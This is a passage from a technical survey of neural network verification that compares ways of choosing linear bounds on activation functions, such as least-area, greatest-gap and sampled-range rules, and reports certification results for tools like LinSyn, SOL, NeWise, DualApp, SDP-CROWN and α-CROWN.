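The fifth step ensures that the lines are sound, however inaccurate the trained model is. It uses IbexOpt, a global optimiser based on interval arithmetic, and considers all permitted values of l, u and z together. One correction has to cover the worst case in the square, so most intervals get lines that are higher than necessary, though using small squares limits the excess.

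Paulsen and Wang predict the tangent point rather than the slope because they observed that the tangent point is usually close to a linear function of l and u, whereas the slope is highly nonlinear. The centre rule explains this. Wherever the envelope follows a smooth curve at the midpoint, the best tangent point is (l + u)/2, which is linear in l and u. The slope there is the activation function's derivative at the midpoint, so it is as nonlinear as the derivative itself.

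For the five activation functions tested, preparation took between 5.6 and 17.7 hours of processor time, over 90% of it for the final correction. The work divides easily among processors. During verification, the program only has to round l down and u up to find the right square, then evaluate a short formula. If an interval extends beyond [−10, 10], the program uses much looser interval bounds instead.

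### A guaranteed distance from the optimum

Unlike LinSyn and the example-guided method, SOL guarantees how close its gap volume is to the minimum. The user chooses a tolerance ε, and the program returns a sound bound whose gap volume exceeds the least possible by at most ε. SOL needs a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the function can change per unit of input.

For an upper line, SOL works as follows:

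1. Divide the interval into equal cells and sample the function at the middle of each.
2. Find the line that lies on or above all the samples and has the lowest height at the centre of the interval.
3. For each cell, calculate how large the gap at its sample must be to guarantee that the line is sound throughout the cell. Subtract the actual gap to get the shortfall.
4. If any cell's shortfall exceeds ε/V, where V is the width of the interval, split that cell in half and return to step 2.
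5. Raise the line by ε/V.

Before the last step, the line solves a problem with fewer constraints than the real one, so its signed gap area is no larger than the optimum. The last step raises the line to make it sound, which adds exactly ε to the area. Because a sound line's area is at least the optimum, the final area is guaranteed to exceed the optimum by at most ε. In the sigmoid example, the signed gap area is 0.233 before the correction and 0.305 after it, and the optimum is 0.281.

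The required gap in step 3 comes from the Lipschitz constant L. The function and the line each change by at most L per unit, so the gap between them can shrink by at most 2L per unit. In a cell that extends a distance r on either side of its sample, a gap of 2Lr is therefore enough. However, the best line touches the function somewhere, and cells near that point have almost no gap. For the sigmoid on [−1, 3.5], L is 0.25, and with ε = 0.001 this condition alone would require cells only 0.0009 wide near the touching point. If SOL used cells of that width everywhere, it would need about 5,000.

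SOL avoids this by splitting only the cells that need it and by using a second condition for functions whose derivative also has a Lipschitz constant, L₂. If the function and the line differ in slope by s at the sample, a gap of sr + ½L₂r² is sufficient. Near a touching point inside the interval, s is almost zero, and the remaining term shrinks with the square of the cell's width. In the sigmoid example, a cell centred on the touching point can be about 150 times as wide as the first condition allows.

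With d inputs, the cells are cubes, and SOL splits each one into 2ᵈ smaller cubes. Biktairov and Deshmukh prove that the running time is at most proportional to ε^(−2d). A linear function is a bad case because the best bound touches it everywhere, so SOL has to split every cell. On ordinary activation functions, the time grew much more slowly, roughly with the square of log(1/ε).

For functions of one input, a simpler search replaces the general linear-programming solver. The search tries a height h at the centre m. A sample at x with value y then requires a slope of at least (y − h)/(x − m) if x is to the right of m, and at most this value if x is to the left. If some slope satisfies all these limits, the search lowers h; otherwise, it raises h. This method was faster than both general solvers tested.

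They compared SOL with LinSyn on 1,000 random intervals within [−3, 3] for each of three functions: GELU, Swish and Log-Log, which is 1 − e^(−eᶻ). With ε = 10⁻⁵, SOL's average distance from the optimum was a tenth of LinSyn's, and SOL took a third of the time.

### Tests on trained networks

Paulsen and Wang inserted LinSyn into AutoLiRPA, so both sets of tests used the same framework but bounded the activation functions differently. They trained four-layer convolutional networks with 2,608 neurons on MNIST and five-layer ones with 5,376 neurons on CIFAR-10. They also trained LSTM networks to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. For each network they took 100 random test inputs and removed those it misclassified. Each pixel could change by up to 8/255 on MNIST and 1/255 on CIFAR-10. In the film reviews, only the numbers representing the first word could change, by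 up to 0.04 each.

| Network | Certified, AutoLiRPA | Time (s) | Certified, LinSyn | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Swish | 34% | 15 | 76% | 796 |
| MNIST, GELU | 1% | 359 | 72% | 814 |
| MNIST, Log-Log | 0% | 38 | 24% | 867 |
| CIFAR-10, Swish | 3% | 69 | 35% | 1,077 |
| CIFAR-10, GELU | 0% | 1,217 | 31% | 1,163 |
| CIFAR-10, Log-Log | 59% | 98 | 69% | 717 |
| LSTM, sigmoid and tanh | 93% | 37 | 91% | 1,074 |
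| LSTM, Log-Log | 16% | 1,072 | 82% | 2,859 |

On seven of the eight networks, LinSyn certified more inputs than AutoLiRPA, often many more, and its intervals for the network outputs were often two to five times narrower. It usually took much longer, except with GELU, which AutoLiRPA has to break into many elementary operations.

The standard LSTM, with sigmoid and tanh, is the exception. Paulsen and Wang suggest that there is little to gain because the two factors in products such as sigmoid(x)·tanh(y) have separate inputs, unlike the factors of Swish. This fits the earlier calculation for that product, in which the best plane for the whole function was only slightly lower at the centre than the planes built from its parts. The LSTM with Log-Log also multiplies functions of separate inputs, but AutoLiRPA must break up Log-Log, which probably explains the large difference there. POPQORN,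 whose bounds are designed for the standard LSTM, certified 93% in 1,517 seconds. LinSyn was faster, but its reported result in that comparison is 90%.

On the image networks with Swish and GELU, the example-guided method certified zero to two percentage points fewer images than LinSyn and took 25–36% as long, excluding preparation. AutoLiRPA certified no images on the four networks that used Mish or LiSHT, which are constructed similarly to Swish. The example-guided method certified 28% on MNIST and 29% on CIFAR-10 with Mish, and 11% and 0% with LiSHT.

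Paulsen and Wang also report that the method's output sets were about 2 to 10 times smaller than AutoLiRPA's, with ratios from 0.59 to 0.09. They define the size of an output set as the volume of a box, which has ten dimensions for these classifiers. If the ratios compare volumes, a typical output interval was only 5–21% narrower. Such a small gain is hard to reconcile with LinSyn's much larger reductions on the same Swish and GELU networks, so the ratios probably compare widths instead. The smallest ratio, 0.09, came from the CIFAR-10 network with LiSHT, where neither method certified any image, so output bounds can improve greatly and still be too loose to prove anything.

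Biktairov and Deshmukh repeated the comparison of AutoLiRPA and LinSyn on the six image networks and added SOL. Their times come from a single computer:

| Network | Certified, SOL (ε = 10⁻³) | Time, SOL (s) | Time, LinSyn (s) | Time, AutoLiRPA (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Swish | 76% | 100 | 410 | 9 |
| MNIST, GELU | 73% | 100 | 430 | 230 |
| MNIST, Log-Log | 23% | 96 | 450 | 23 |
| CIFAR-10, Swish | 37% | 150 | 550 | 35 |
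| CIFAR-10, GELU | 31% | 150 | 580 | 700 |
| CIFAR-10, Log-Log | 69% | 87 | 360 | 50 |

SOL matched LinSyn's certification rate or exceeded it by up to two percentage points, in about a quarter of the time. Tightening the tolerance from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁷ roughly doubled or tripled the time, but raised the certification rate on only one network, by one percentage point. The output bounds improved by less than 1%.

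### How much of the gain is due to volume

The large improvements come from bounding a function whole instead of in pieces. Balunović and colleagues found the same for image transformations. For small shifts, bounding the whole transformation certified 90% of images, compared with 14% using hand-designed bounds for its individual steps. The rates were 75% and 23% for changes of scale, and 38% and 12% for shearing.

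These comparisons don't isolate the effect of minimising volume, because the whole-function bounds would be tighter by almost any sensible measure. In the Swish example, the least-area lower line is above AutoLiRPA's on about four fifths of the interval, by as much as 6.8 at the right end. A rule that minimised the largest gap would also avoid AutoLiRPA's line. LinSyn, SOL and the example-guided method all try to minimise volume, so comparing them with one another doesn't test that criterion against an alternative either.

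Also, the advantage over AutoLiRPA was measured against its 2022 version. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) extended the verifier α,β-CROWN to split cases on functions such as GELU and on the products in LSTMs. Its component α-CROWN now has a custom relaxation for GELU. Using it, Kern and colleagues certified 64 images on the MNIST network before any slope optimisation, whereas AutoLiRPA had certified 1%.

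An experiment with DeepG shows more directly how certification changes with the size of the gap. Balunović and colleagues varied the number of samples and the tolerance of the correction, for images rotated by up to 2° and rescaled by up to 5%. The average distance between the upper and lower planes is their total gap volume divided by the volume of the parameter box:

| Average distance | Certified | Tolerance | Samples | Time (s) |
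|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.032 | 54.8% | 0.1 | 100 | 1.1 |
| 0.010 | 96.5% | 0.01 | 100 | 1.2 |
| 0.006 | 97.8% | 0.001 | 1,000 | 4.9 |
| 0.005 | 98.2% | 0.00001 | 10,000 | 46.1 |

Reducing the average distance to a third of its original value raised the certification rate by over 40 percentage points, but then halving it added less than two. As with SOL, extra precision made little difference once the volume was close to its minimum. Even the large increase is weak evidence for volume as such. Only the tolerance changed between the first two rows, which moves a plane closer to the function without changing its slope. The closer plane dominates the other, so every measure of tightness would rank the two in the same order. An experiment has to compare bounds that cross to test the volume criterion itself.

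## Other local measures, and tests of them on the same networks

Area is only one way to score a line at a single neuron. Other measures usually give lines that cross the least-area ones, so running both kinds in the same verifier directly tests the rule of minimizing area.

### Measures other than area

Minimising the area between the two lines can give a different result from minimising each line's gap to the activation separately only if the two slopes are tied. In DeepZ, for example, both lines around a ReLU whose input range [l, u] straddles zero have the chord's slope, u/(u − l).

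That slope also minimises the greatest vertical gap below ReLU. For the lower line az, the gap is zero at the kink and grows to −al at the left end of the interval and (1 − a)u at the right end. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, at a = u/(u − l). On [−1, 1.5] this gives slope 0.6 and a greatest gap of 0.6, whereas the least-area slope, 1, gives a gap of 1 at the left end.

In the network with two hidden neurons, slope 0.6 gives y ≥ 0.1, so the proof succeeds where the least-area line failed. Integrating the squared gap is a compromise between the two measures. It gives a slope of a = u³/(u³ − l³), or about 0.77, and the bound y ≥ −0.07, so the proof narrowly fails.

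The ranking reverses if the output is y = h₁ − h₂. Slope 1 then gives the true minimum, −2, while slope 0.6 gives a looser bound, −2.6.

The greatest gap does limit the error in the output bound. In a network with one hidden layer, this error is at most the sum, over the hidden neurons, of the greatest gap times the absolute value of the output weight. In the two-neuron network, slope 0.6 gives an output bound at most 0.6 below the one from the best slope, whatever the weight on h₂. This shortfall can reach 1 for slope 1 and 1.5 for slope 0. If the weight on h₂ is −w, with w uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, slope 0.6 also has the smallest average shortfall, 0.3, compared with 0.5 for slope 1.

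The weights of trained networks aren't distributed this way. Fast-Lin's lower line is parallel to the chord, so the earlier comparison with CROWN in effect tested minimizing the greatest gap against minimizing the area. Minimizing the area gave certified radii 19–26% larger.

Parallel lines minimise the greatest gap for other functions too, provided that the chord is sound on one side. Suppose the chord is the lower line, and let D be the activation function's greatest height above it. Any sound upper line must be at least D above the chord where the function reaches that height. The difference between two lines is linear, so the upper line is also at least D above the chord at one end of the interval. The chord meets the function there, so the upper line's greatest gap is at least D. Raising the chord by D gives a sound upper line whose gap never exceeds D.

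A third measure is based on the ends of the interval. It selects the least-area upper line that is exact at the right end and the least-area lower line that is exact at the left end. Zhang and colleagues proved these lines best for certain sigmoid-like networks. For an increasing function, the lines have the same range of heights as the function itself. For a straddling ReLU, the rule always gives the lower line y = 0, which leads to an output bound of −0.55 in the two-neuron network.

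The three measures select different upper lines for the sigmoid on [−1, 3.5]:

| Upper line | Gap area | Greatest gap | Gap at right end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent at the centre | 0.281 | 0.196 | 0.196 |
| Tangent parallel to the chord | 0.288 | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| Tangent at the right end | 0.864 | 0.574 | 0 |

The line parallel to the chord gives an area only 2.5% above the minimum, while the tangent at the right end gives three times the minimum.

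Weighting the gap by how often each pre-activation occurs only moves the point where the best line touches the envelope, from the midpoint of the interval to the mean pre-activation. For ReLU, the best slope is still 0 or 1 unless that mean is exactly zero, so a weighted average never singles out an intermediate slope such as 0.6.

When linear bounds on a function of several inputs tie in volume, another measure can break the tie. For example, the average of the two McCormick upper planes for a product xy has the smallest maximum gap of all the tied upper planes, half that of either McCormick plane.

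### Area, greatest gap and exact ends on sigmoid networks

Zhang and colleagues tested these measures on 20 sigmoid networks from public benchmarks, of which 11 were convolutional and nine fully connected. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST. For each network, they averaged the certified radius over about 100 images.

In this comparison, VeriNet represents the least-area method. When the chord is a sound bound on one side, DeepCert uses the tangent parallel to it on the other side, which minimises the greatest gap there. In other cases it appears to use the same lines as VeriNet, judging by Zhang and colleagues' example. RobustVerifier derives its lines from a Taylor expansion at the midpoint.

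VeriNet had the largest radius on 13 networks and DeepCert on the other seven, though for two CIFAR-10 networks the paper's results tables are inconsistent about which was larger. Their radii never differed by more than 3%, which is unsurprising because the two tools often use identical or nearly identical lines. RobustVerifier had the smallest radius on every network, by as much as 22%.

To see where the small differences came from, Zhang and colleagues tracked the pre-activation intervals through two networks with five hidden layers. VeriNet's intervals were mostly narrower than DeepCert's on the network where VeriNet did better, but on the other network they became wider than DeepCert's from layer to layer. A tiny advantage at each neuron can therefore build up, but the area between the lines doesn't predict which tool will have that advantage.

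Their own tool, NeWise, uses lines that are exact at the ends, and here the differences were much larger. The table shows average certified radii for eight of the 20 networks:

| Network | NeWise (exact ends) | DeepCert (parallel) | VeriNet (least area) | RobustVerifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional, 3 layers, 2 filters | 0.0607 | 0.0579 | 0.0580 | 0.0569 |
| MNIST, convolutional, 8 layers | 0.1191 | 0.0878 | 0.0882 | 0.0685 |
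| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional, 6 layers | 0.0735 | 0.0695 | 0.0691 | 0.0626 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 6 layers | 0.0229 | 0.0224 | 0.0223 | 0.0212 |
| MNIST, fully connected, 3 × 200 | 0.0080 | 0.0091 | 0.0091 | 0.0079 |
| MNIST, fully connected, 6 × 500 | 0.0685 | 0.0778 | 0.0776 | 0.0665 |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected, 5 × 100 | 0.0071 | 0.0078 | 0.0079 | 0.0066 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected, 5 × 100 | 0.0033 | 0.0037 | 0.0037 | 0.0033 |

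NeWise gave a larger radius than the other three tools on all 11 convolutional networks. Its advantage over VeriNet was usually 1–6%, but reached 35% on the eight-layer network. On all nine fully connected networks, its radius was 5–12% smaller than those of VeriNet and DeepCert. Bounds with three times the minimum area can therefore give a larger radius on convolutional networks and a smaller one on fully connected networks.

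Zhang and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks are more likely to be monotonic because the neurons in a layer share weights. That would make them more like the non-negative networks for which NeWise's lines are provably best. But a shared filter can still contain both positive and negative weights, and Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how monotonic the networks were.

MaxLin's success on convolutional networks with max pooling fits the same pattern. In the earlier example with inputs in [0, 4] and [1, 2], the upper planes of MaxLin and Ti-Lin have the same volume and the same greatest gap (1.5), but only MaxLin's never exceeds the function's true maximum. So of the three local measures, only keeping the range exact favours MaxLin's plane, which did better.

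NeWise had the largest average radius on all 22 sigmoid networks trained with non-negative weights, exceeding VeriNet's by 3–61%. This result adds to the theorem about such networks, which covers individual outputs but not the differences between them. However, the weight restriction may reduce accuracy, since these networks classified only about 40% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly.

The improvements of 251% and 122% given in the paper's introduction are in the standard deviation of the radius across images, not its average. On the eight-layer convolutional network where the improvement was 122%, the average radius was 74% larger than RobustVerifier's.

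The same applies to a test on 20 networks with one hidden layer, where gradient descent on the output bound replaced the local rules. Zhang and colleagues' main results give only the standard deviations of the radii, which were 22–161% larger than with the local rules. They observed that averages and standard deviations tended to rise together, so the average radii probably increased too, but these percentages don't show by how much.

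### Measuring tightness where the inputs really fall

All these rules use the proven pre-activation interval, which may be much wider than the actual range of values. *A Tale of Two Approximations* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measured this excess on a small sigmoid network with two hidden layers, using 50,000 choices of weights and input intervals. The computed output ranges were mostly 50–100% wider than the real ones, and over 300% wider in more than a tenth of cases.

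Their tool, DualApp, estimates the real range and chooses lines for that. It works as follows:

1. Compute the proven interval by the usual back-substitution.
2. Run perturbed images through the network and record the lowest and highest pre-activation of each neuron. The images are either 1,000 random samples or the results of a gradient step in each direction.
3. For the upper line, try the tangent at the highest recorded value. For the lower line, try the tangent at the lowest.
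4. Keep a tangent only if it is sound on the whole proven interval. Otherwise, use the line that passes through the far end of the graph and just touches the curve.

If the chord is sound on one side, DualApp keeps it there and adjusts only the other line. Sampling can miss extreme values, but this can't make the result unsound, because step 4 checks the line against the proven interval. (The printed formula for the fallback upper line uses the left end of the sampled range, which could be unsound. The matching formula for lower lines correctly uses the end of the proven interval.)

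Suppose the proven interval is [−1, 3.5] but the recorded values run from 0 to 2. NeWise would use the tangent at 3.5 as the upper line, and DualApp would use the tangent at 2. Over [0, 2], the average gap is 0.183 for NeWise's line and 0.059 for DualApp's. The least-area line for the proven interval has a smaller average gap there, 0.017, but it is not exact at 2.

On 16 sigmoid networks, DualApp had a larger average radius than NeWise, DeepCert, VeriNet and RobustVerifier in every case, with an average improvement of 10.6%. Its radius was 2.5–29% larger than VeriNet's on convolutional networks and 0.5–5% larger on fully connected ones. Its gains over NeWise were 2–19% and 2–23% respectively, so it did not have NeWise's weakness on fully connected networks. DualApp took 3 to 17 times as long as the other tools on all but the smallest network.

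Xue and colleagues attribute the improvement to a better estimate of the real range, but their results suggest that at least part of it has another cause. In the first hidden layer, a pre-activation is an affine function of the image, so its proven interval is already exact when each pixel can change by up to ε. A network with one hidden layer therefore has no excess range to remove. Yet on such a network with 50 neurons, DualApp still had a larger radius (0.0362) than VeriNet (0.0356) and NeWise (0.0328).

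On a network with one hidden layer of 150 neurons, a gradient step of ε finds each neuron's exact range, apart from rounding. But the certified radius was largest with a step of about 0.45ε, which covers only the middle 45% of that range. When the interval lies on the concave side of the sigmoid, a step of zero would put the upper tangent at the midpoint, as in the least-area rule, and a full step would put it at the right end, as in NeWise, so the best step put it between the points that the two measures favor.

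Random sampling also produces a narrow range, because each pre-activation adds up many independent pixel changes that mostly cancel. With 784 pixels and normally distributed weights, 1,000 uniform samples would typically cover only about a twelfth of a first-layer interval, so the resulting tangents would be close to those of the least-area rule. In a separate comparison, the gradient method, which produces a wider range, gave larger radii than random sampling on all 16 networks.

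### A box and a ball

The measures so far treat each neuron's interval separately. Together, these intervals form a box, but the values in a layer may never reach its corners. If an adversary can change an image by an ℓ2 distance of up to ρ, the input region is a ball, and changing one pixel a lot leaves less room to change the others. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how much precision a verifier can lose by choosing its lines for the surrounding box.

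Their example is f(x) = −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂), where (x₁, x₂) lies in a disc of radius 1 around zero. Each input has the interval [−1, 1], so the best upper line for each ReLU is the chord 0.5x + 0.5. Adding the two lines gives

f(x) ≥ −0.5(x₁ + x₂) − 1.

This plane is exact at all four corners of the square, but the corners lie outside the disc. Since ReLU(x) = (x + |x|)/2, the difference between f(x) and −0.5(x₁ + x₂) is −0.5(|x₁| + |x₂|), which is at least −0.707 on the disc. Replacing the constant −1 with −0.707 therefore still gives a lower bound there, and it raises the plane's minimum over the disc from −1.707 to −1.414, the true minimum of f.

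No choice of line for a single ReLU could achieve this, because either input can reach −1 or 1 when the other is zero. The improvement comes from considering both inputs together. The new plane also has the least gap volume over the disc, since no other sound plane is higher at the disc's centre. The volume criterion therefore still works here if it is applied to the whole layer over the disc.

For a layer of n ReLUs, let c be the vector of their weights in the expression to be bounded, g the chosen slopes, and x̂ the centre of a ball of radius ρ. The task is to find a constant h such that c·ReLU(x) ≥ g·x + h throughout the ball. Chiu and colleagues derive one from semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices. A penalty argument gives the same formula:

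1. Choose any λ > 0 and add ½λ(‖x − x̂‖² − ρ²) to c·ReLU(x) − g·x. The added term is never positive inside the ball, so the minimum of the sum over all x is a valid h.
2. The sum contains a separate quadratic expression for each xᵢ, which is easy to minimise for positive and negative xᵢ in turn.
3. Adding the minima gives

h = −½[λ(ρ² − ‖x̂‖²) + ‖φ‖²/λ], where φᵢ = min(cᵢ − gᵢ − λx̂ᵢ, gᵢ + λx̂ᵢ, 0).

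The verifier can adjust λ to make h as large as possible. This adds only one parameter per layer, compared with about n² for a full semidefinite relaxation.

If the ball is centred at zero, the best λ gives h = −ρ‖φ‖₂, with φᵢ = min(cᵢ − gᵢ, gᵢ, 0), and Chiu and colleagues prove that no larger h is sound for those slopes. With the slopes that back-substitution uses on the box, the constant is −ρ‖φ‖₁. The ℓ1 norm of n numbers can be up to √n times their ℓ2 norm, so using the box can make the constant up to √n times as large in magnitude. In the example, n = 2 and the constants differ by a factor of exactly √2. The proof of this factor covers only a single layer and a ball centred at zero, so its size in a deep network has to be measured in experiments.

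Chiu and colleagues added the method to α-CROWN, which optimises slopes by gradient descent, and tested the first 200 images of each dataset. An attack gave an upper limit on the share of images that any verifier could certify:

| Network | ρ | Upper limit from attack | α-CROWN | SDP-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.0 | 54% | 1.5% | 32.5% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.3 | 84.5% | 0% | 81.5% |
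| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 24/255 | 52.5% | 6% | 43.5% |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 8/255 | 72.5% | 2.5% | 63.5% |

Better slopes alone would not have closed this gap. Linear programs using the tightest single-neuron relaxation certified only 10% on the small MNIST network and took 0.6 hours per image, even though they constrained the input to the ball.

Chiu and colleagues trained the networks so that small input changes could have only a limited effect on the output. This favours methods that account for the total size of a change. A simple method of this kind multiplies limits on how much each layer can stretch a change. On the large CIFAR-10 network, it certified 47.5% of images, far more than α-CROWN did.

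### Volume for groups of neurons

The value of one neuron can limit the values another can take, even when the network's input region is a box. Some verifiers therefore bound several neurons jointly, with inequalities that involve all their inputs and outputs. The tightest such region is the joint convex hull, which has 2k dimensions for k neurons with one input each. *PRIMA* (2021), which introduced a verifier of this kind, notes that combining the neurons' separate hulls gives a region larger by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

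The earlier example with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) shows the effect. With x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1], each pre-activation ranges over [−2, 2], but the sum of their absolute values never exceeds 2, so the pair lies in a diamond rather than the full square. The separate hulls are two triangles of area 2, with a combined four-dimensional volume of 4. Restricting the pre-activations to the diamond reduces the volume to 3.33. The joint hull has five corners and a volume of 0.67, and it lowers the upper bound on h₁ + h₂ from 3 to the true maximum, 2.

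If the pre-activations could vary independently over the whole square, the joint hull would equal the product of the two triangles, and bounding the neurons jointly would gain nothing. Grouping neurons is therefore useful when their inputs are strongly related.

A layer has far too many possible groups to compute a hull for each. Tang, Zheng and Liu, in *Boosting Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxation for Neural Network Verification*, a paper presented in October 2023, choose groups by estimated volume. They cite the least-area rule for single neurons as the model for this idea. Their tool, FaGMR, calculates two numbers for each group without constructing its hull:

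- A high estimate, which multiplies the volume of the region that contains the pre-activations by the widths of the output intervals.
- A low estimate, which multiplies all 2k input and output widths together and divides by (2k)!.

FaGMR compares the groups that contain a given neuron. It discards a group whose low estimate is at least the high estimate of a group already selected. If a new group's high estimate is no larger than the greatest low estimate among the selected groups, the new group replaces them all.

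The high estimate is a true upper bound on the volume, but the low estimate is not always a lower bound, although Tang and colleagues state that it is. A thin region along a diagonal can have wide intervals and almost no volume. In the diamond example, the low estimate is 2.67, four times the volume of the joint hull. The error can't make a proof unsound, because FaGMR uses the estimates only to choose groups. However, FaGMR may discard a group because the low estimate doesn't account for how strongly the group's inputs are related.

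Volume can also be small just because the intervals are narrow. In Tang and colleagues' example with five neurons, FaGMR keeps six of the ten possible pairs, including all four that contain the neuron with the narrowest interval. Comparing the joint hull with the product of the separate hulls would measure the benefit of grouping more directly.

FaGMR is built on PRIMA, so the experiments isolate the choice of groups fairly well. Both tools used groups of three neurons:

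| Network | Groups, PRIMA | Groups, FaGMR | Time, PRIMA (s) | Time, FaGMR (s) | Proved, PRIMA | Proved, FaGMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 × 200 | 1,500 | 877 | 69 | 58 | 958 | 959 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 259 | 126 | 90 | 97 | 924 | 926 |
| CIFAR-10, medium convolutional | 2,400 | 1,800 | 252 | 224 | 295 | 295 |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 7,000 | 1,100 | 408 | 199 | 158 | 158 |

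FaGMR proved at least as much as PRIMA with fewer groups, and usually in less time. PRIMA ran out of memory on two problems for the large MNIST network, which accounts for FaGMR's two extra proofs there. These results show that many of PRIMA's groups were unnecessary, but not that volume is the best way to find the useful ones, since Tang and colleagues didn't test an equally small random selection.

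*Convex Hull Approximation for Activation Functions* (Ma, Wang and Bai, 2025) makes the hulls themselves faster to compute. Its method, WraAct, approximates joint hulls for sigmoid, tanh, max pooling and other functions, and handles up to eight input dimensions in ten seconds. On 100 test problems, it raised the number of proofs from under 10 with single-neuron bounds to over 40, and proved up to 20 more than PRIMA. Compared with PRIMA's hull construction, it was on average 400 times as fast and 150 times as precise, with half as many constraints. If the precision figure is a ratio of volumes, the improvement per dimension is much smaller. The hull for four neurons has eight dimensions, so a 150-fold reduction in volume corresponds to a factor of only 1.9 in each.

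*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) chooses neurons by their estimated effect on the network's output instead of by the volume of their hull. It selects only two or three neurons from one layer at a time and bounds them jointly. Within the verifier Marabou, this method solved 301 of 344 problems, compared with 202 using DeepPoly's single-neuron bounds and 94 using groups drawn from nearly all neurons. Processing the larger set of groups often used up the time limit of almost four hours. On one network, however, the larger set solved all 36 problems, while the small selection solved 29.

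Shmuel and Katz still use volume to set the slopes of the remaining single-neuron bounds, but they measure it in the space of the network's inputs. They use back-substitution to turn the bounds on the output into linear inequalities on the input, then choose the slopes that minimise the volume of the region these inequalities enclose. Unlike the gap volume at a single neuron, this volume depends on every layer's weights.

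## Experiments that choose bounds by the network's output

A verifier can also ignore local measures and adjust its lines until the output bound stops improving, which takes many rounds of back-substitution instead of one. Several experiments have measured how much the extra computation helps. The most recent starts from least-area lines, so it shows directly how much can be gained by adjusting them.

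### The algorithm

Slope optimisation resembles training a network, except that the weights stay fixed and the lines change:

1. Give every neuron a starting pair of lines, using a local rule such as least area.
2. Describe each adjustable line by one number, usually its slope, and calculate the intercept from that number so that the line is always sound.
3. Run back-substitution to get the output bound.
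4. Differentiate the output bound with respect to all the slopes at once, using the same software that computes gradients in training.
5. Move each slope a small step in the direction that improves the bound. If it leaves its permitted range, move it back to the nearest end.
6. Recompute the pre-activation intervals with the new lines, return to step 3, and keep the best bound found so far.

In the network with two hidden neurons, the least-area slope is a = 1, and the output bound near it is 0.7 − a. Its derivative is −1, so a step size of 0.1 takes the slope to 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. These four steps raise the bound from −0.3 to 0.1, and the proof succeeds. A fifth step takes the slope to 0.5, where the bound equals the exact minimum, 0.2. A sixth could overshoot to 0.4, where the bound is only 0.05, so the verifier keeps the best result.

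If a line touches a smooth activation function at t, a small change in slope rotates the line about that point, so its height at z changes in proportion to z − t. The output bound depends on the line's height at z*, the pre-activation that the current worst-case input produces, so each gradient step moves the touching point towards z*.

Better lines in early layers also narrow the intervals of later neurons, which is why step 6 recomputes them. In *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025) estimated these intervals from random inputs to test how much narrower ones could help. The resulting radius was up to 3.62 times what ordinary verifiers certified. But sampled intervals can miss extreme values, so the guarantee holds only with high probability, and some of the increase may come from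 intervals that are too narrow.

### Gains over fixed lines

Lyu and colleagues call their version of the algorithm FROWN. For ReLU, it adjusts the slope of the lower line between 0 and 1. For sigmoid and tanh, it adjusts the point where a line touches the curve, within the limits that keep the line sound.

They compared FROWN with CROWN, whose lines are its starting point, and with a linear program that may use several lines on each side of a neuron. The networks classified MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 photographs, or faults in an electric motor from sensor readings. These are some of the average certified radii when each input can change by up to ε:

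| Network | CROWN | FROWN | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor, ReLU, 4 layers of 20 | 0.2019 | 0.2247 | 0.2269 |
| Motor, ReLU, 12 layers of 20 | 0.1996 | 0.2496 | 0.2740 |
| Motor, sigmoid, 12 layers of 20 | 0.0782 | 0.1510 | 0.1081 |
| MNIST, ReLU, 20 layers of 20 | 0.0183 | 0.0240 | 0.0245 |
| MNIST, sigmoid, 5 layers of 100 | 0.0156 | 0.0186 | 0.0177 |
| CIFAR-10, ReLU, 8 layers of 2,048 | 0.0087 | 0.0094 | too slow |
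| CIFAR-10, sigmoid, 8 layers of 2,048 | 0.0024 | 0.0033 | too slow |

The gains in the table range from 9% to 93%. They were usually larger for deeper networks, where a poor line affects more layers, and larger for sigmoid than for ReLU. On the shallower CIFAR-10 networks with ReLU, FROWN gained at most 4%, and in one case the radius fell by 0.6%.

The ReLU rows test the area criterion most directly, because CROWN's ReLU lines enclose the least possible area. Its sigmoid lines can enclose more area than necessary, so a least-area rule might have achieved part of the sigmoid gains without optimisation.

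For ReLU, the linear program keeps both lower lines of the triangle, so its result is the best that any slopes can achieve. FROWN obtained about nine tenths of the possible increase on the four-layer motor network and the 20-layer MNIST network, but only two thirds on the 12-layer motor network. For sigmoid, the program had at most three lines on each side of the curve, which don't fully describe it, and FROWN usually did better than the program.

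FROWN was also much faster than the linear program. On the MNIST sigmoid network in the table, it took 13 seconds per image, compared with 22 minutes.

### Optimisation on graphics processors

In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) made slope optimisation fast enough to use inside branch-and-bound. Back-substitution consists mostly of matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor can run it for many cases at once. Their method, α-CROWN, is named after the adjustable slope α of each straddling ReLU.

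Xu and colleagues optimise the intermediate intervals together with the output bound, and point out that the result can be tighter than a linear program's. This doesn't contradict the single-neuron limit, because the linear programs in earlier branch-and-bound verifiers used fixed intervals computed by a faster method. Solving a separate linear program for every interval would remove this advantage but take far longer.

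Replacing linear programs with back-substitution can leave impossible cases unresolved, however. Branch-and-bound may produce a case in which one neuron is active and another inactive, although no input makes both true. A linear-programming solver detects this and discards the case. Back-substitution still returns a number, and if that number is negative, the case stays open. Xu and colleagues therefore use a linear-programming solver when they need this check, but as rarely as possible.

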